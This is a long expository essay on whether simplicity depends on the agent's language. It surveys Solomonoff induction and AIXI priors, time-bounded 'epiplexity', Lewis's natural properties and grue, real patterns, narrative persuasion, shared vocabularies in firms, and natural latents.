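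Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually argue that computable approximations are good enough. When critics object to the choice of language, defenders reply that different versions of the method converge as data accumulate. These two arguments conflict, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

If the first approximation is *p*, a second predictor can give equal weight to *p* and to the hypothesis that the data will follow the sequence that defeats *p*. This second predictor is also computable. If the data follow that sequence, then after ten digits the second predictor gives each correct digit a probability above 0.999, while *p* never gives it more than 1/2. So the agents can either use methods that may disagree forever or appeal to a method that none of them can carry out.

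### When the agent also acts

Convergence can also fail when the agent's choices affect what it sees. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI's behaviour.

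The proof uses a "dogmatic prior." For any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button, we can choose a universal language that gives most of the weight to an environment with a trap. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect. If the agent ever deviates, all later rewards are zero.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the trap has all but about a thousandth of the weight. Deviating then has an expected value of less than 0.001, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. The agent never sees evidence against the trap, because it would have to deviate to get any. With suitable languages, AIXI using one universal language can score almost as low as any agent could when judged by another, and an agent that does nothing can count as almost perfectly intelligent.

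Requiring a short translator to and from some reference machine doesn't always exclude such languages. In the example, ten digits are enough to run the reference machine's programs on the bad machine. The translator in the other direction needs a fixed overhead plus a description of the policy and the threshold, so it can also be short if these are simple. Two agents can therefore behave differently even when the translators between their languages are short. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only shifts the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

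One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes bad priors as a problem for AIXI, and mentions Thompson sampling, which adds exploration, as a way to reduce it. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent whose long-run performance doesn't depend on the language, but to explore, it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

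### Limited computing time

Two observers who share a language can also disagree about structure if one has less time to compute. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for this, because it measures only a program's length, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the time limit into the definition. Their observer chooses among programs that assign probabilities to possible data and finish within a time limit T. As in minimum description length, the best program P\* has the smallest value of

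|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program, X is the data and E is the average over the data that might occur. For P\*, the first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure that this observer can extract. The second is their time-bounded entropy, the part that remains random to the observer.

The two parts can change a great deal with the time limit. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed of *k* digits into a long string of *n* digits that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time can try every seed until one produces the string, then describe the string in about *k* digits plus the length of the generator.

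For an observer whose time grows only as some fixed power of *n*, Finzi and colleagues prove that the random part is at least *n* − 2 − *n*ε digits and the structure at most *c* + *n*ε. Here *c* is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test may have over guessing. The same string is thus highly compressible for the first observer and almost pure noise for the second. (The result assumes that such generators exist, which modern cryptography relies on but nobody has proved.)

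A time limit also weakens the invariance theorem, because translation takes time. An observer who receives scrambled data can unscramble them first. The description then grows by the length of the unscrambling program, as before, but Finzi and colleagues can guarantee this only if the observer also gets the extra time to run that program. Encryption is fast to apply but slow to undo without the key. Two observers with the same time limit could therefore receive the same information in different forms and disagree about its structure by far more than a fixed number of digits.

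An observer with less time can sometimes find more structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules turn the cells of a grid on or off at each step, and shapes emerge that move and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited time can calculate every step from the rules and doesn't need to recognise the shapes. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with less time would learn the kinds of shape and how they behave, and so might extract more structure than the rules contain. Working memory has a similar effect in the 2024 model, where an agent that can load every pixel has no use for a short codeword for "H".

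## Can the world settle which features are simple?

Mathematically, a universal computer that prints a million random digits from a one-digit program is as legitimate as any other. To rule it out, we need some fact from outside mathematics. Philosophers have looked for one in the properties of things, the experiences an agent can tell apart, the measurements people can make and the regularities in the data. If any of these fixed what counts as simple, we could criticise an agent's code even if it was efficient.

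### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and would be even if nobody had ever thought about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates this with examples: being green is more natural than being grue, and being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. "Natural" here is the opposite of "arbitrary" or, in Lewis's word, "gerrymandered".

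The perfectly natural properties are at the top of Lewis's scale. A full account of which things have which of these properties would describe the world completely. Lewis thought physics had a central part in identifying them, so we shouldn't expect a list until physicists have a final theory. He ranked every other property by its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones, counting it as more natural if the definition is shorter and less complex. Suppose being charged and being next to something are both perfectly natural. Then being next to something charged is more natural than being next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged.

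In effect, Lewis picks one possible code, in which a property's codeword is its definition, built from names for perfectly natural properties. He needed such a code for his account of laws of nature. He thought that laws are the generalisations in the best summary of all the particular facts, and that simpler summaries are better. Since a summary can be simple in one language and complex in another, he required its predicates to name natural properties.

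Theodore Sider objected in 1995 that green is far removed from physics, so its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties may be infinitely long. The definition of grue may be too. Length would then make the two equally natural, although they are the standard example of a difference in naturalness. Most philosophers who use the idea of naturalness still accept length as a rough guide, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a rough guide can't serve as a measure when the definitions are infinitely long.

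### A head start for natural hypotheses

Lewis's ranking concerns properties, and by itself it doesn't tell anyone what to expect. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, makes the connection by giving more natural hypotheses a higher initial probability. Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, sets out the method in three steps:

1. Work out which properties are natural.
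2. Describe each possible world using only predicates for natural properties.
3. Give a world a higher initial probability the simpler its description is.

Suppose someone will examine five emeralds, and the switching time *t* in the definition of grue comes after the third. In one possible world, all five are green, which a speaker of grue and bleen would describe as "grue, grue, grue, bleen, bleen". In another, the emeralds are "green, green, green, blue, blue". These two descriptions have the same structure, so we can't use length to choose between them. If green and blue are natural and grue and bleen are not, the method requires us to rewrite the first description as "green" five times. The first description is then simpler than the second, so the world in which emeralds stay green starts out more probable.

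Bradley's method depends on its first step, which assumes that, given all the properties that things in a world have, we can tell without further observation which ones are perfectly natural. He considers the properties of fundamental physics plausible candidates, but grants that the question of how we identify perfectly natural properties "has not received enough attention". Physicists can't simply find them by experiment, because they need initial probabilities to draw conclusions from experiments, and the method was supposed to provide those probabilities.

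Scorzato makes a similar point about quarks. It is hard to explain why being a quark is more natural than many properties like grue, except by saying that quarks appear in our best theories. But if that is the reason, we can't use naturalness to decide which theories to prefer.

The blog post *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws* describes a pragmatic version of naturalness, in which a property is natural if humans currently find it simple and easy to work with. This version is easier to check, because we can find out which properties those are. But as the post notes, fish or intelligent aliens with different senses may consider our regularities gerrymandered, so simplicity again depends on the agent.

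*Is naturalness natural?* argues that being perfectly natural is not itself a natural property, though one would expect it to be if the perfectly natural properties are the important ones. If the paper is right, the distinction that the whole ranking relies on has a long or complicated definition by Lewis's measure.

### Natural words, unnatural grammar

Even if we knew the natural properties, we would still have to measure how simple a description is. Avni compares a 19-character program that prints 0 forever with a 55-character program that prints twenty 0s and then 1s forever. But a programming language could include the command "twentyzeros()", which prints the second sequence in 13 characters and so makes it simpler than the first in that language.

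Restricting the predicates doesn't prevent this. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, the output of "twentyzeros()" refers only to natural properties. The unnatural part is in the grammar, the rules for combining predicates.

Sider's 2011 version of the theory extends naturalness to grammar, so one can ask whether "and" is more natural than "or", just as one can ask whether green is more natural than grue. A fact of this kind could exclude "twentyzeros()". It could also settle whether "one or the other but not both" is a basic operation, and so how complex it is for a row of three pixels to have an odd number of white ones. This extension completes Lewis's theory, but it adds a second kind of fact that we have no agreed way to check.

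### Which experiences can the agent tell apart?

Avni proposes a method that uses only facts about which experiences are indistinguishable to an agent, without relying on natural properties. Roughly, two experiences are indistinguishable if swapping them would make no difference to the agent's state of mind at any time.

The agent numbers its experiences in order, starting from 0. An experience that is indistinguishable from an earlier one gets the same number, and any other experience gets the next unused number. Seeing green, blue, green and red gives the pattern 0 1 0 2. Seeing blue, green, blue and red gives the same pattern, because the method records only which experiences match, not what they are like.

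Here are the two emerald worlds again, with *t* after the third emerald.

| What a person sees | The same run in grue and bleen | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| green, green, green, green, green | grue, grue, grue, bleen, bleen | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| green, green, green, blue, blue | grue, grue, grue, grue, grue | 0 0 0 1 1 |

The agent then gives simpler patterns a higher initial probability, as in Bradley's last step. If 00000 is simpler than 00011, the agent should expect emeralds to keep looking the same. The words in the middle column don't affect this, because the pattern would be the same if a person called the experiences "Alice" and "Bob".

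This removes the dependence on vocabulary, but "twentyzeros()" is still a problem, because it would make the pattern with the switch the simpler one. Avni acknowledges that he takes a good measure of simplicity for granted. He argues only that, given such a measure, his method needs fewer further assumptions than Bradley's. He accepts that both methods fail if no such measure exists.

Avni imagines Martians whose senses differ from ours. They see no colours, but they hear a beep whenever they encounter something grue and silence when they encounter something bleen. If emeralds stay green, a Martian hears three beeps and then silence, so its pattern is 00011. If emeralds turn out to be grue, the beeps continue and the pattern is 00000. The Martian should therefore expect the fourth emerald to be grue, which means blue.

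Avni accepts this result. After a run of beeps, it seems right to expect another beep, and how beeps relate to human colours is irrelevant to the Martian. He can also say that his rule is the same for everybody, since a human and a Martian assign the same initial probability to the pattern 00000. But the two would bet on opposite readings from a meter that showed the wavelength of the next emerald. Their predictions now depend on the differences they can perceive rather than the words they use.

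That is still progress, since an agent can rename its experiences at will but can't choose which ones it is able to tell apart. Bradley objects to a related approach, which goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, because differences in what people can tell apart shouldn't affect their expectations about the world. For example, suddenly growing receptors for infrared light shouldn't change a person's initial probabilities. Avni replies that it wouldn't. The person would treat the new receptors as evidence that they will soon have an unfamiliar kind of experience, and would update as usual.

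A more damaging difficulty is that most people have probably never had two experiences that were exactly alike. No two sunrises look the same, so the numbers for a whole life would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The simplest continuation is that every future experience will be new, which doesn't support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Avni sets this difficulty aside because his theory, like Bradley's, is about ideal reasoners, not ordinary humans.

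The question of which features are simple is hard to set aside for a real agent. The emerald example works only because it leaves out the shape of each stone, the light in the room and the agent's mood. Someone has to decide that colour counts and the rest doesn't. In the 2024 model, that means deciding which features should get short codewords, which is the decision the method was supposed to help us make.

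### What can a single measurement show?

Scorzato also wants to tie simplicity to experience, but to public measurements instead of private sensations. On his account, a theory may use any concepts, natural or not, provided it explains how to get from those concepts to something people can measure directly. This explanation counts towards the theory's length.

The result of a direct measurement must be a central value inside a convex region of possible values (one that contains every point between any two of its points). A single thermometer reading can give "20 degrees, give or take one" but not "either 20 degrees or 30 degrees, give or take one", although someone could infer the second from several measurements.

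He defines the complexity of a theory M as

C(M) = the shortest length of the assumptions, over all formulations equivalent to M in any language.

Two formulations are equivalent if they have the same logical consequences and let people measure the same things with the same precision. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program in one fixed language, whereas Scorzato searches for the shortest formulation across all languages. The measurement condition stops that formulation from shrinking to a single symbol.

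Grue fails the condition near the time *t*, because a reading taken with a slightly inaccurate clock splits into two separate regions when described in terms of grue and bleen. A person who measures grue directly has to report one large region that covers both, and so loses precision.

Grue is also hard to apply long after *t*. In a drawer of green emeralds, those first seen before *t* are grue and the others are bleen. If nobody recorded when each was first seen, we can tell that they are all green but not which are grue. Scorzato concedes that this obstacle is only practical, since people could have recorded the dates but had no reason to.

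A speaker of grue could try to reverse the argument. To a Martian with a slightly inaccurate clock, a beep near *t* is a single result. It becomes two possibilities, green before *t* or blue after it, only when somebody translates it into colours. So the condition favours green because our instruments respond to wavelength. If every instrument responded to grue, a theory about green would need the extra definition instead.

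Scorzato would answer that instruments are harder to create than words. Any grue detector we know how to build contains a colour meter and a clock. Scientists do invent new devices, but not just by coining a term, and he describes what we can measure as "neither fixed nor arbitrary". Simplicity depends less on the agent here than in Avni's method, since people with different eyes can share a spectrometer. It still depends on the agent to some degree, because what people can measure depends on the technology they have.

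### The cost of a short formulation

The trick behind grue can protect any theory from its exceptions. Scorzato uses the example of a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters have to assume that people in general lie less than 1 percent of the time, but that people who claim to have lived in Bielefeld always lie. They can hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived there. Their assumption then becomes "Ξ-people lie less than 1 percent of the time", which is as short as the ordinary assumption about people.

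To use Ξ-people as a basic concept throughout science, researchers would have to ask everyone in every survey and medical trial whether they had lived in Bielefeld. Existing records don't include this information, so the short theory can't express the measurements we already have as precisely as the long one can. The two theories therefore aren't equivalent.

For some theories, the obstacle is physical. Scorzato's 2012 paper considers a ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table, where tiny differences in starting position soon lead to very different paths. The usual laws for how the ball's position and momentum change take about 35 characters, plus a description of the table's edge. If ξ stands for the ball's starting position and momentum, the law of motion becomes "ξ is constant", because these initial values never change.

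To compare this law with observations, we have to connect ξ with the ball's current position. We could write out the connection, which gets longer with every bounce, or claim that we measure ξ directly. A simpler system shows why the second option fails. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step doubles it and drops any whole part. If a measurement after ten steps shows that the current number lies between 0.29 and 0.31, the starting number could be in any of 1,024 separate intervals, each about 0.00002 wide. An ordinary measurement of the current number therefore doesn't confine the starting number to a single interval, which violates the condition.

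This is a better test than grue, because it concerns a real physical theory and the failure doesn't depend on anyone's record-keeping. But it rules out only the most obvious short formulation. Scorzato acknowledges that another might succeed, but holds that the sceptic has to produce it. In the same paper he thought the grue example had too few consequences to reveal the problem. In later papers he applies the condition to grue too, by accounting for the clock's error.

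### Patterns that shorten the data

The data may contain structure whether or not anyone has a word for it. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that data contain a pattern exactly when "there is some more efficient way" to describe them than the bit map, which records them digit by digit. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, call this the founding insight of a tradition.

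The word "some" means that a pattern doesn't depend on the agent's code and can exist even if nobody has found the shorter description. An agent with no short codeword for "all white" may store a nearly white board pixel by pixel, but the board still has a pattern that the agent has missed.

Dennett's criterion needs a particular language, or at least a limited range of them. If "some description" could be in any language, every string longer than one digit would have a pattern, because for any given string, some universal computer has a one-digit program that produces it. Suñé and Martínez reply that changing the language changes a string's complexity only by a constant. They also cite the argument that the bias is negligible if the reference computer is small enough.

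This is a good reply for large data sets. If a description in one language is a billion digits shorter than the bit map, adding a translator of a thousand digits hardly reduces the saving, and speakers of both languages will agree that there is a pattern. If the saving is only 20 digits, the translator is longer than the saving, and the speakers may disagree. Most of what an agent holds in working memory is closer to this small case.

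### Which patterns does the data need?

Knowing that the data have a pattern doesn't tell us what the pattern is. James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to count a pattern as real only if leaving it out would lose information. Suñé and Martínez use an artificial example to show that the definition in Ladyman and Ross's 2007 book counts too many patterns as real.

A1, A2 and A3 are random strings of 200 megabytes each. A is the three joined together, and the data set D is A written twice, so D is 1,200 megabytes long. Q is A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. The table shows how long a program must be to print D if it can read one or more of these strings.

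| Strings the program can consult | Length of the program |
|---|---|
| none | about 600 MB |
| A | almost nothing |
| A1 | about 400 MB |
| Q | about 400 MB |
| A1 and Q | about 400 MB |

Q is no more useful than A1, and half of it is noise. It still passes Suñé and Martínez's simplified version of Ladyman and Ross's test, which excludes a string only if some shorter string is enough to reconstruct all of D. No string shorter than 600 megabytes is enough.

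Suñé and Martínez repair the test with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(D|P), which is the length of the shortest program that prints D with the help of P. They call a string Q dispensable if there is another string P for which

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The equation means that Q adds nothing to what P already reveals about D, and the inequality means that P is simpler. A pattern is real if it carries information about some data set and isn't dispensable for it. When P is A1, the noisy string Q is dispensable, but A1 is not.

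This test depends on the language more than Dennett's does, because it compares the complexities of the patterns themselves. On a universal computer with a one-digit program for Q, A1 can still take about 200 megabytes. Nothing, including A1, is then simpler than Q, so the noisy string counts as real. A limit on the size of the reference computer would exclude this one, which has 400 megabytes of Q built into it. But when the complexities of two candidate patterns differ by only a few digits, a very small change to the computer can reverse their order.

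The choice of data matters as well. Any random string is a real pattern in a data set that consists of two copies of it. Suñé and Martínez therefore require data sets to come from actual research, but leave open what exactly qualifies. Researchers, however, usually choose to record what their existing concepts make worth recording. A community that never recorded when it found its emeralds would have no data in which grue could appear.

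### Are all patterns real?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that we can separate real patterns from the rest at all. He treats a pattern as something that we subtract from the data, leaving a remainder. Any data can be the sum of any pattern and a suitable remainder. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 8, 9 split up in all of these ways:

| Pattern | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
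| 5, 5, 5, 5 | −2, 0, 3, 4 |
| 9, 1, 7, 2 | −6, 4, 1, 7 |

Scientists use several patterns in the same data. McAllister's example is the height of the sea. At the largest scale, the surface is a flattened globe, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. Uneven gravity adds hills and valleys, so the sea is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, winds and differences in density produce smaller patterns, such as the sea being 0.2 metres higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other. The more complicated patterns leave less of the data unexplained than the simple globe does.

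McAllister argues that anyone who considers only some patterns real must find a detectable difference between those and the others. They can't appeal to knowledge of which structures the world contains, because patterns in data are our only evidence of those structures. He finds the criteria of Dennett, Ladyman and Ross insufficient, and concludes that "if any pattern is real, then all patterns must be".

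The sea shows that there is no single correct pattern, but not that 9, 1, 7, 2 is as good as 2, 4, 6, 8. Suppose the series went on for a thousand numbers, rising by twos with a remainder of 1 or 2 each time. We could state the rule once and then use one digit per number for the remainder. If 9, 1, 7, 2 continued at random, recording that pattern would take about as much room as recording the data, and we would still need to record the remainder. Economy of description therefore allows many overlapping patterns, but not all of them.

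This answer assumes a language in which counting by twos has a short description. McAllister's conclusion is harder to resist if every language is allowed. If only a limited range is allowed, the conclusion holds only for short series, where the savings are small enough to be cancelled by the length of a translator between languages.

### What is wrong with an odd code?

Suppose an agent sees colours as we do, but has an efficient code with a one-digit codeword for "grue" and a very long one for "green". Under these proposals, that code isn't a mistake as long as the agent only uses it to store things. The agent may just need more working memory than we do to think about green emeralds.

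If the agent treats its short codewords as a guide to what is probable, it is mistaken by Bradley's method, because grue isn't natural. It would be mistaken even if emeralds did turn out to be blue after *t*, since the fault lies in its initial probabilities and not in its predictions. Avni would also judge it mistaken, but because its experiences follow the same pattern as ours and its vocabulary doesn't justify expecting a change.

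Under Avni's method, a justified expectation can also turn out wrong through bad luck. He describes a Venusian who sees colours and also hears a beep for every grue object, on a planet where all emeralds are grue. After twenty green emeralds, each with a beep, the Venusian justifiably expects another green one with a beep, but then *t* arrives and the next emerald is blue.

Scorzato judges the agent's theory, not its code. He holds that scientists prefer one theory to another if it is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and clearly better in at least one of these respects. This rule has the same form as the efficiency requirement for codes, but it discards much more because the length of a theory includes the definitions of its terms. A theory of grue emeralds that fits the data no better than the usual one is therefore discarded. The agent departs from scientific practice, though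 Scorzato doesn't claim that this makes its theory false.

Whether an odd code fits the patterns can depend on where the agent is. Of the two factories that make two-pixel boards, the first makes mostly white-white boards and the second mostly white-black. An agent at the first factory that uses the second factory's code needs 2.5 digits per board on average, while the bit map needs two and the first factory's own code needs 1.75. By Dennett's criterion, the boards have a pattern that the agent's code does not exploit. The same code would be the best available at the second factory, so the agent is unlucky to be at the first. On McAllister's view, the patterns its code picks out are as real as any others, so the agent is merely different from its neighbours, though it would still run out of working memory sooner than they would.

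## What happens when agents with different codes must share what they know?

An agent whose code differs from its neighbours' may run out of working memory on problems they find easy, but it may also notice things they miss. Akerlof and colleagues suggest that two agents with different codes can gain by talking, even if both already know the colour of every pixel.

In standard economic models, people who cooperate talk because they have different information, and they have nothing left to say once they have exchanged it. In the 2024 model, agents may need several rounds of communication because one agent can use a conclusion the other reports as a premise.

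### Taking turns

Suppose a row of sixteen pixels is all white, and two agents each have a working memory of L = 2. Agent A has one-digit codewords for "all white" in rows of two and eight pixels. Agent B has a one-digit codeword for "all white" in rows of four. Their other one-digit codewords for parts of the row stand for features the picture doesn't have.

On its own, A can combine two white pairs and conclude that four pixels are white. It can't go further, because its codeword for four white pixels is too long to load with anything else. B can't even combine two pairs, so it never learns about more than two pixels at once. Together, they can work out that the whole row is white:

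1. A works out that each group of four is white and tells B.
2. B has a short codeword for four white pixels, so it combines the groups, concludes that each half of the row is white, and tells A.
3. A has a short codeword for eight white pixels, so it combines the two halves.

If B had the same code as A, it would get stuck in the same place and have nothing to add. If B had no short codeword for four white pixels, it could remember A's report but not build on it. Akerlof and colleagues conclude that talking back and forth helps most when the agents' codes are "different, but not too different".

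### How a simple narrative settles a question

A speaker can also change a listener's mind without supplying any new facts. In the July 2026 version, Akerlof and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Judge, the voter who knows two good and two bad traits of a politician who has seven traits in all. Depending on where he starts, he can settle on "good egg" (at most two bad traits) or "bad egg" (at most two good ones).

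Mr Judge's knowledge favours neither verdict. Of the eight possible combinations of the three unknown traits, one makes the politician a good egg, one makes him a bad egg, and six make him neither.

A campaigner now tells Mr Judge that the politician is a good egg and reminds him of the two good traits. Akerlof and colleagues define a narrative in this version as a conjecture and some facts that support it. Mr Judge tests "good egg" against only those two traits and accepts it, because the fit is just above his threshold of 0.5. When a rival campaigner later points to the two bad traits, "good egg" stays in his mind and rules out "bad egg". It stays because it leaves only 29 possible combinations of traits, while knowing two traits leaves 32.

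If the rival had spoken first, Mr Judge would have settled on "bad egg" in the same way. The advantage of speaking first depends on how many traits the politician has.

| Traits | Fit of "good egg" with two good traits | Combinations left by "good egg" | Combinations left by two traits | Does the first speaker win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 16 | 8 | no, the rival can still persuade him |
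| 6 | 0.65 | 22 | 16 | no, the rival can still persuade him |
| 7 | 0.53 | 29 | 32 | yes |
| 8 | 0.45 | 37 | 64 | no, he never accepts the verdict |

At this threshold, the first verdict becomes fixed only with exactly seven traits. If he accepted any fit above 0.3, the verdict would become fixed with seven to ten traits. The strategy therefore needs a listener who accepts verdicts on little evidence, and a subject complicated enough that a verdict narrows it down more than a couple of facts do.

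The rival may do better by attacking the accepted verdict than by proposing another. If Mr Judge reconsiders "good egg" with the two bad traits in mind, its fit is −1.33. If that is low enough for him to drop it, he becomes open to "bad egg". But the first campaigner can then win him back the same way, so speaking first gives a lasting advantage only when the listener rarely drops a verdict.

Akerlof and colleagues connect this with evidence that early information counts for more. In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people who heard a list of someone's traits formed a better impression of that person when the good traits came first. Akerlof and colleagues also suggest that this effect is why political campaigns sometimes release damaging news about their own candidate before an opponent can. Asch's experiment shows that order matters, but it doesn't show that an early judgment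 blocks later ones, because people might just pay less attention towards the end of a list.

In the 2024 model, a simple narrative has the further advantage of a short codeword. In the basic model of July 2026, the listener only needs a concept for the narrative. Akerlof and colleagues say that in practice this means the narrative must be simple, but their model doesn't imply this, because it treats all concepts as equally easy to use.

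In either version, the listener's code matters, not the speaker's. A slogan that is simple for the campaigner may be complex for half the audience.

### The price of a common language

In these examples, speakers can report any feature without penalty. They can't do this by sending their codewords, because the string 0 may mean different things to different agents. They need a public language, which has a limited number of words.

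Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat study the best use of a limited vocabulary in "Language and the Theory of the Firm" (2007). Akerlof and colleagues cite it as work on the limits of communication rather than thought. In the paper's model, each word covers one or more kinds of event. Someone who hears a broad word has to spend time finding out which of these events has happened. The best code therefore has precise words for frequent events and broad words for rare ones.

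Suppose a repair firm has two offices. In each office, a receptionist uses one of two words to tell a mechanic what is wrong with a machine. There are four kinds of fault: *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The mechanic needs one minute for each kind of fault that the word covers. In the north office 70 percent of faults are *a*, in the south office 70 percent are *d*, and in both offices each of the other three kinds accounts for 10 percent.

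| Meanings of the two words | Average minutes in the north | Average minutes in the south |
|---|---|---|
| "*a*" and "*b*, *c* or *d*" | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| "*d*" and "*a*, *b* or *c*" | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| "*a* or *b*" and "*c* or *d*" | 2 | 2 |

Each office does best with a precise word for its most common fault. With that code, the north office needs an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 minutes per message. If both offices must use the same code and are equally busy, the third code is best, although each office needs 0.4 minutes more per message than with its own best code.

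A common code is still worthwhile if the offices talk to each other often enough. Suppose that a mechanic who hears an unfamiliar word has to check all four kinds of fault, and that a fraction *s* of messages go from one office to the other. With separate codes, the average time is

1.6(1 − *s*) + 4*s*,

which exceeds 2 minutes if *s* is more than one sixth.

Crémer, Garicano and Prat also consider a manager who translates between units, so each can keep its own code. In the example, when a quarter of messages go between the offices, a translator is better than a common code if each translated message takes less than 3.2 minutes in total, including the manager's time.

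In this model, the number of words is limited but their length doesn't matter. A fault is easy to talk about if it has its own word, much as a feature is easy to think about in the basic model of July 2026 if the agent has a concept for it. In both cases, the best vocabulary depends on who is using it. The offices also have to agree on the common code in advance, and it isn't obvious that two strangers could communicate without such an agreement.

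### Can strangers arrive at the same categories?

In the forum post *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine a customer in a foreign country who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender brings another glass of the same drink, although the customer could have meant any blue drink or any drink with 10 percent alcohol. The customer and the bartender both predict by Solomonoff's method, which favours short programs. Wentworth and Lorell ask when two such agents would sort the drinks in the same way.

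They assume that both agents observe the same objects, in the form of binary strings *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and use the same computer, TM. Each agent looks for a description with a common part, Λ, and a separate remainder φᵢ for each object, so that

TM(Λ, φᵢ) = *xᵢ*.

The common part, Λ, is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions. The mediation condition requires that Λ and all the remainders are together at most ε digits longer than the shortest description of this form that produces every object. The redundancy condition requires that, for each object, Λ and some remainder are together at most ε′ digits longer than the shortest description of this form that produces that object. The remainders may differ between the two conditions.

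Mediation requires Λ to include whatever several objects have in common, because the description would otherwise repeat it. Redundancy limits Λ to what all the objects share, because anything else would make the description of an object that lacks it longer than necessary.

For example, suppose ten strings all begin with the same 1,000 random digits, and each ends with 200 random digits of its own. The table compares several candidates for Λ, ignoring a few digits of overhead.

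| What Λ contains | Digits to describe all ten strings | Digits to describe one string |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| half of the common digits | 7,500 | 1,200 |
| all of the common digits | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| the common digits and one string's own digits | 3,000 | 1,400 for the other nine |
| all ten strings | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Only the common digits reach the minimum in both columns. Another agent might store them in reverse order, but a short program would convert its version into the first agent's.

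Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(*x*)).

Here K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, K(*x*) is the complexity of all the objects together, and O(…) means at most a constant multiple of what is in the brackets. They compare Λ to a pipe between the objects that anything two objects share has to pass through. Λ′ contains only what every object shares, so it must be recoverable from Λ. If both agents find natural latents, each can compute the other's latent from its own.

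The bartender can then make a new drink by combining the common part with a new random remainder. The customer can describe the new drink almost as briefly using their own common part, so they recognise it as the same kind of drink.

With several kinds of drink, the agents also have to agree on how to group them. Suppose drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 share another, and drinks 6 and 8 share a third. If drinks from different groups share no information, only one grouping is possible, because two drinks must be grouped together exactly when they share information. The customer can then identify a category by pointing at one glass.

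### How much do the error terms allow?

The guarantee is only useful if the error terms are small compared with Λ. If the objects have a total complexity of a million digits, the logarithm is about 20, but Wentworth and Lorell don't give the constant that multiplies it. If the agents use different computers, ε and ε′ must also include the length of the program that simulates one computer on the other. If that program were a million digits long, the guarantee would not be useful for the 1,000 common digits in the example.

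Small resemblances between objects also weaken the guarantee. Suppose two of the ten strings share 100 of their remaining digits. The shortest description of all ten strings has 2,900 digits. If Λ leaves out the 100 shared digits, the description of all ten is 100 digits too long, so ε = 100. If Λ includes them, the description of each of the other eight strings is 100 digits too long, so ε′ = 100. An error of 100 digits is tolerable next to 1,000 common digits, but the error from many such resemblances would not be.

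Some sets of objects have no natural latent. If string 1 shares a long pattern with string 2, and string 2 shares a different one with string 3, the mediation condition requires Λ to contain both patterns, but the redundancy condition rules both out. In a real bar, all drinks are liquids in containers, so different kinds of drink do share information.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that agents describe drinks using background knowledge, which already covers what all drinks have in common. But each agent may rely only on knowledge it expects the other to have, so their agreement about drinks depends on earlier agreement about many other things. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most of this background knowledge too, but they don't prove it.

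One commenter finds the mathematics interesting but objects that the post has no rigorous examples and no proof that natural latents exist. The commenter suggests making objects by running one fixed program on different random strings, and expects the program to usually be a natural latent for them. The ten strings above are a simple case. Such examples would prove that natural latents are possible, but not that ordinary things like drinks have them.

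Even if two agents find the same latent, their codewords for it may differ in length. The theorem shows that both agents can extract the same information from the objects, but not that they can hold it in mind equally easily.

### Agents that want different things

The same commenter also objects that categories depend partly on values, because agents care about some features more than others. Wentworth and Lorell's two agents both aim to describe all the objects as briefly as possible. *Natural Abstraction*, another forum post, discusses what happens when agents have different aims.

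In its model, an agent observes the state of the environment but has to act on one of a limited number of signals, so it must decide which states to group under the same signal. Any grouping is best for some agent. For example, if we paid an agent one pound each time it named the right group, no other grouping with that many signals would earn it as much. Task-optimal codes vary with the task in a similar way.

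Agents can still agree that more detail is better, whatever their aims. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible aim exactly when the second can be reproduced from the first by discarding or blurring some of it. This theorem rarely helps an agent choose between vocabularies of the same size, because two different groupings with the same number of groups each contain information the other lacks, so each is better for some agents.

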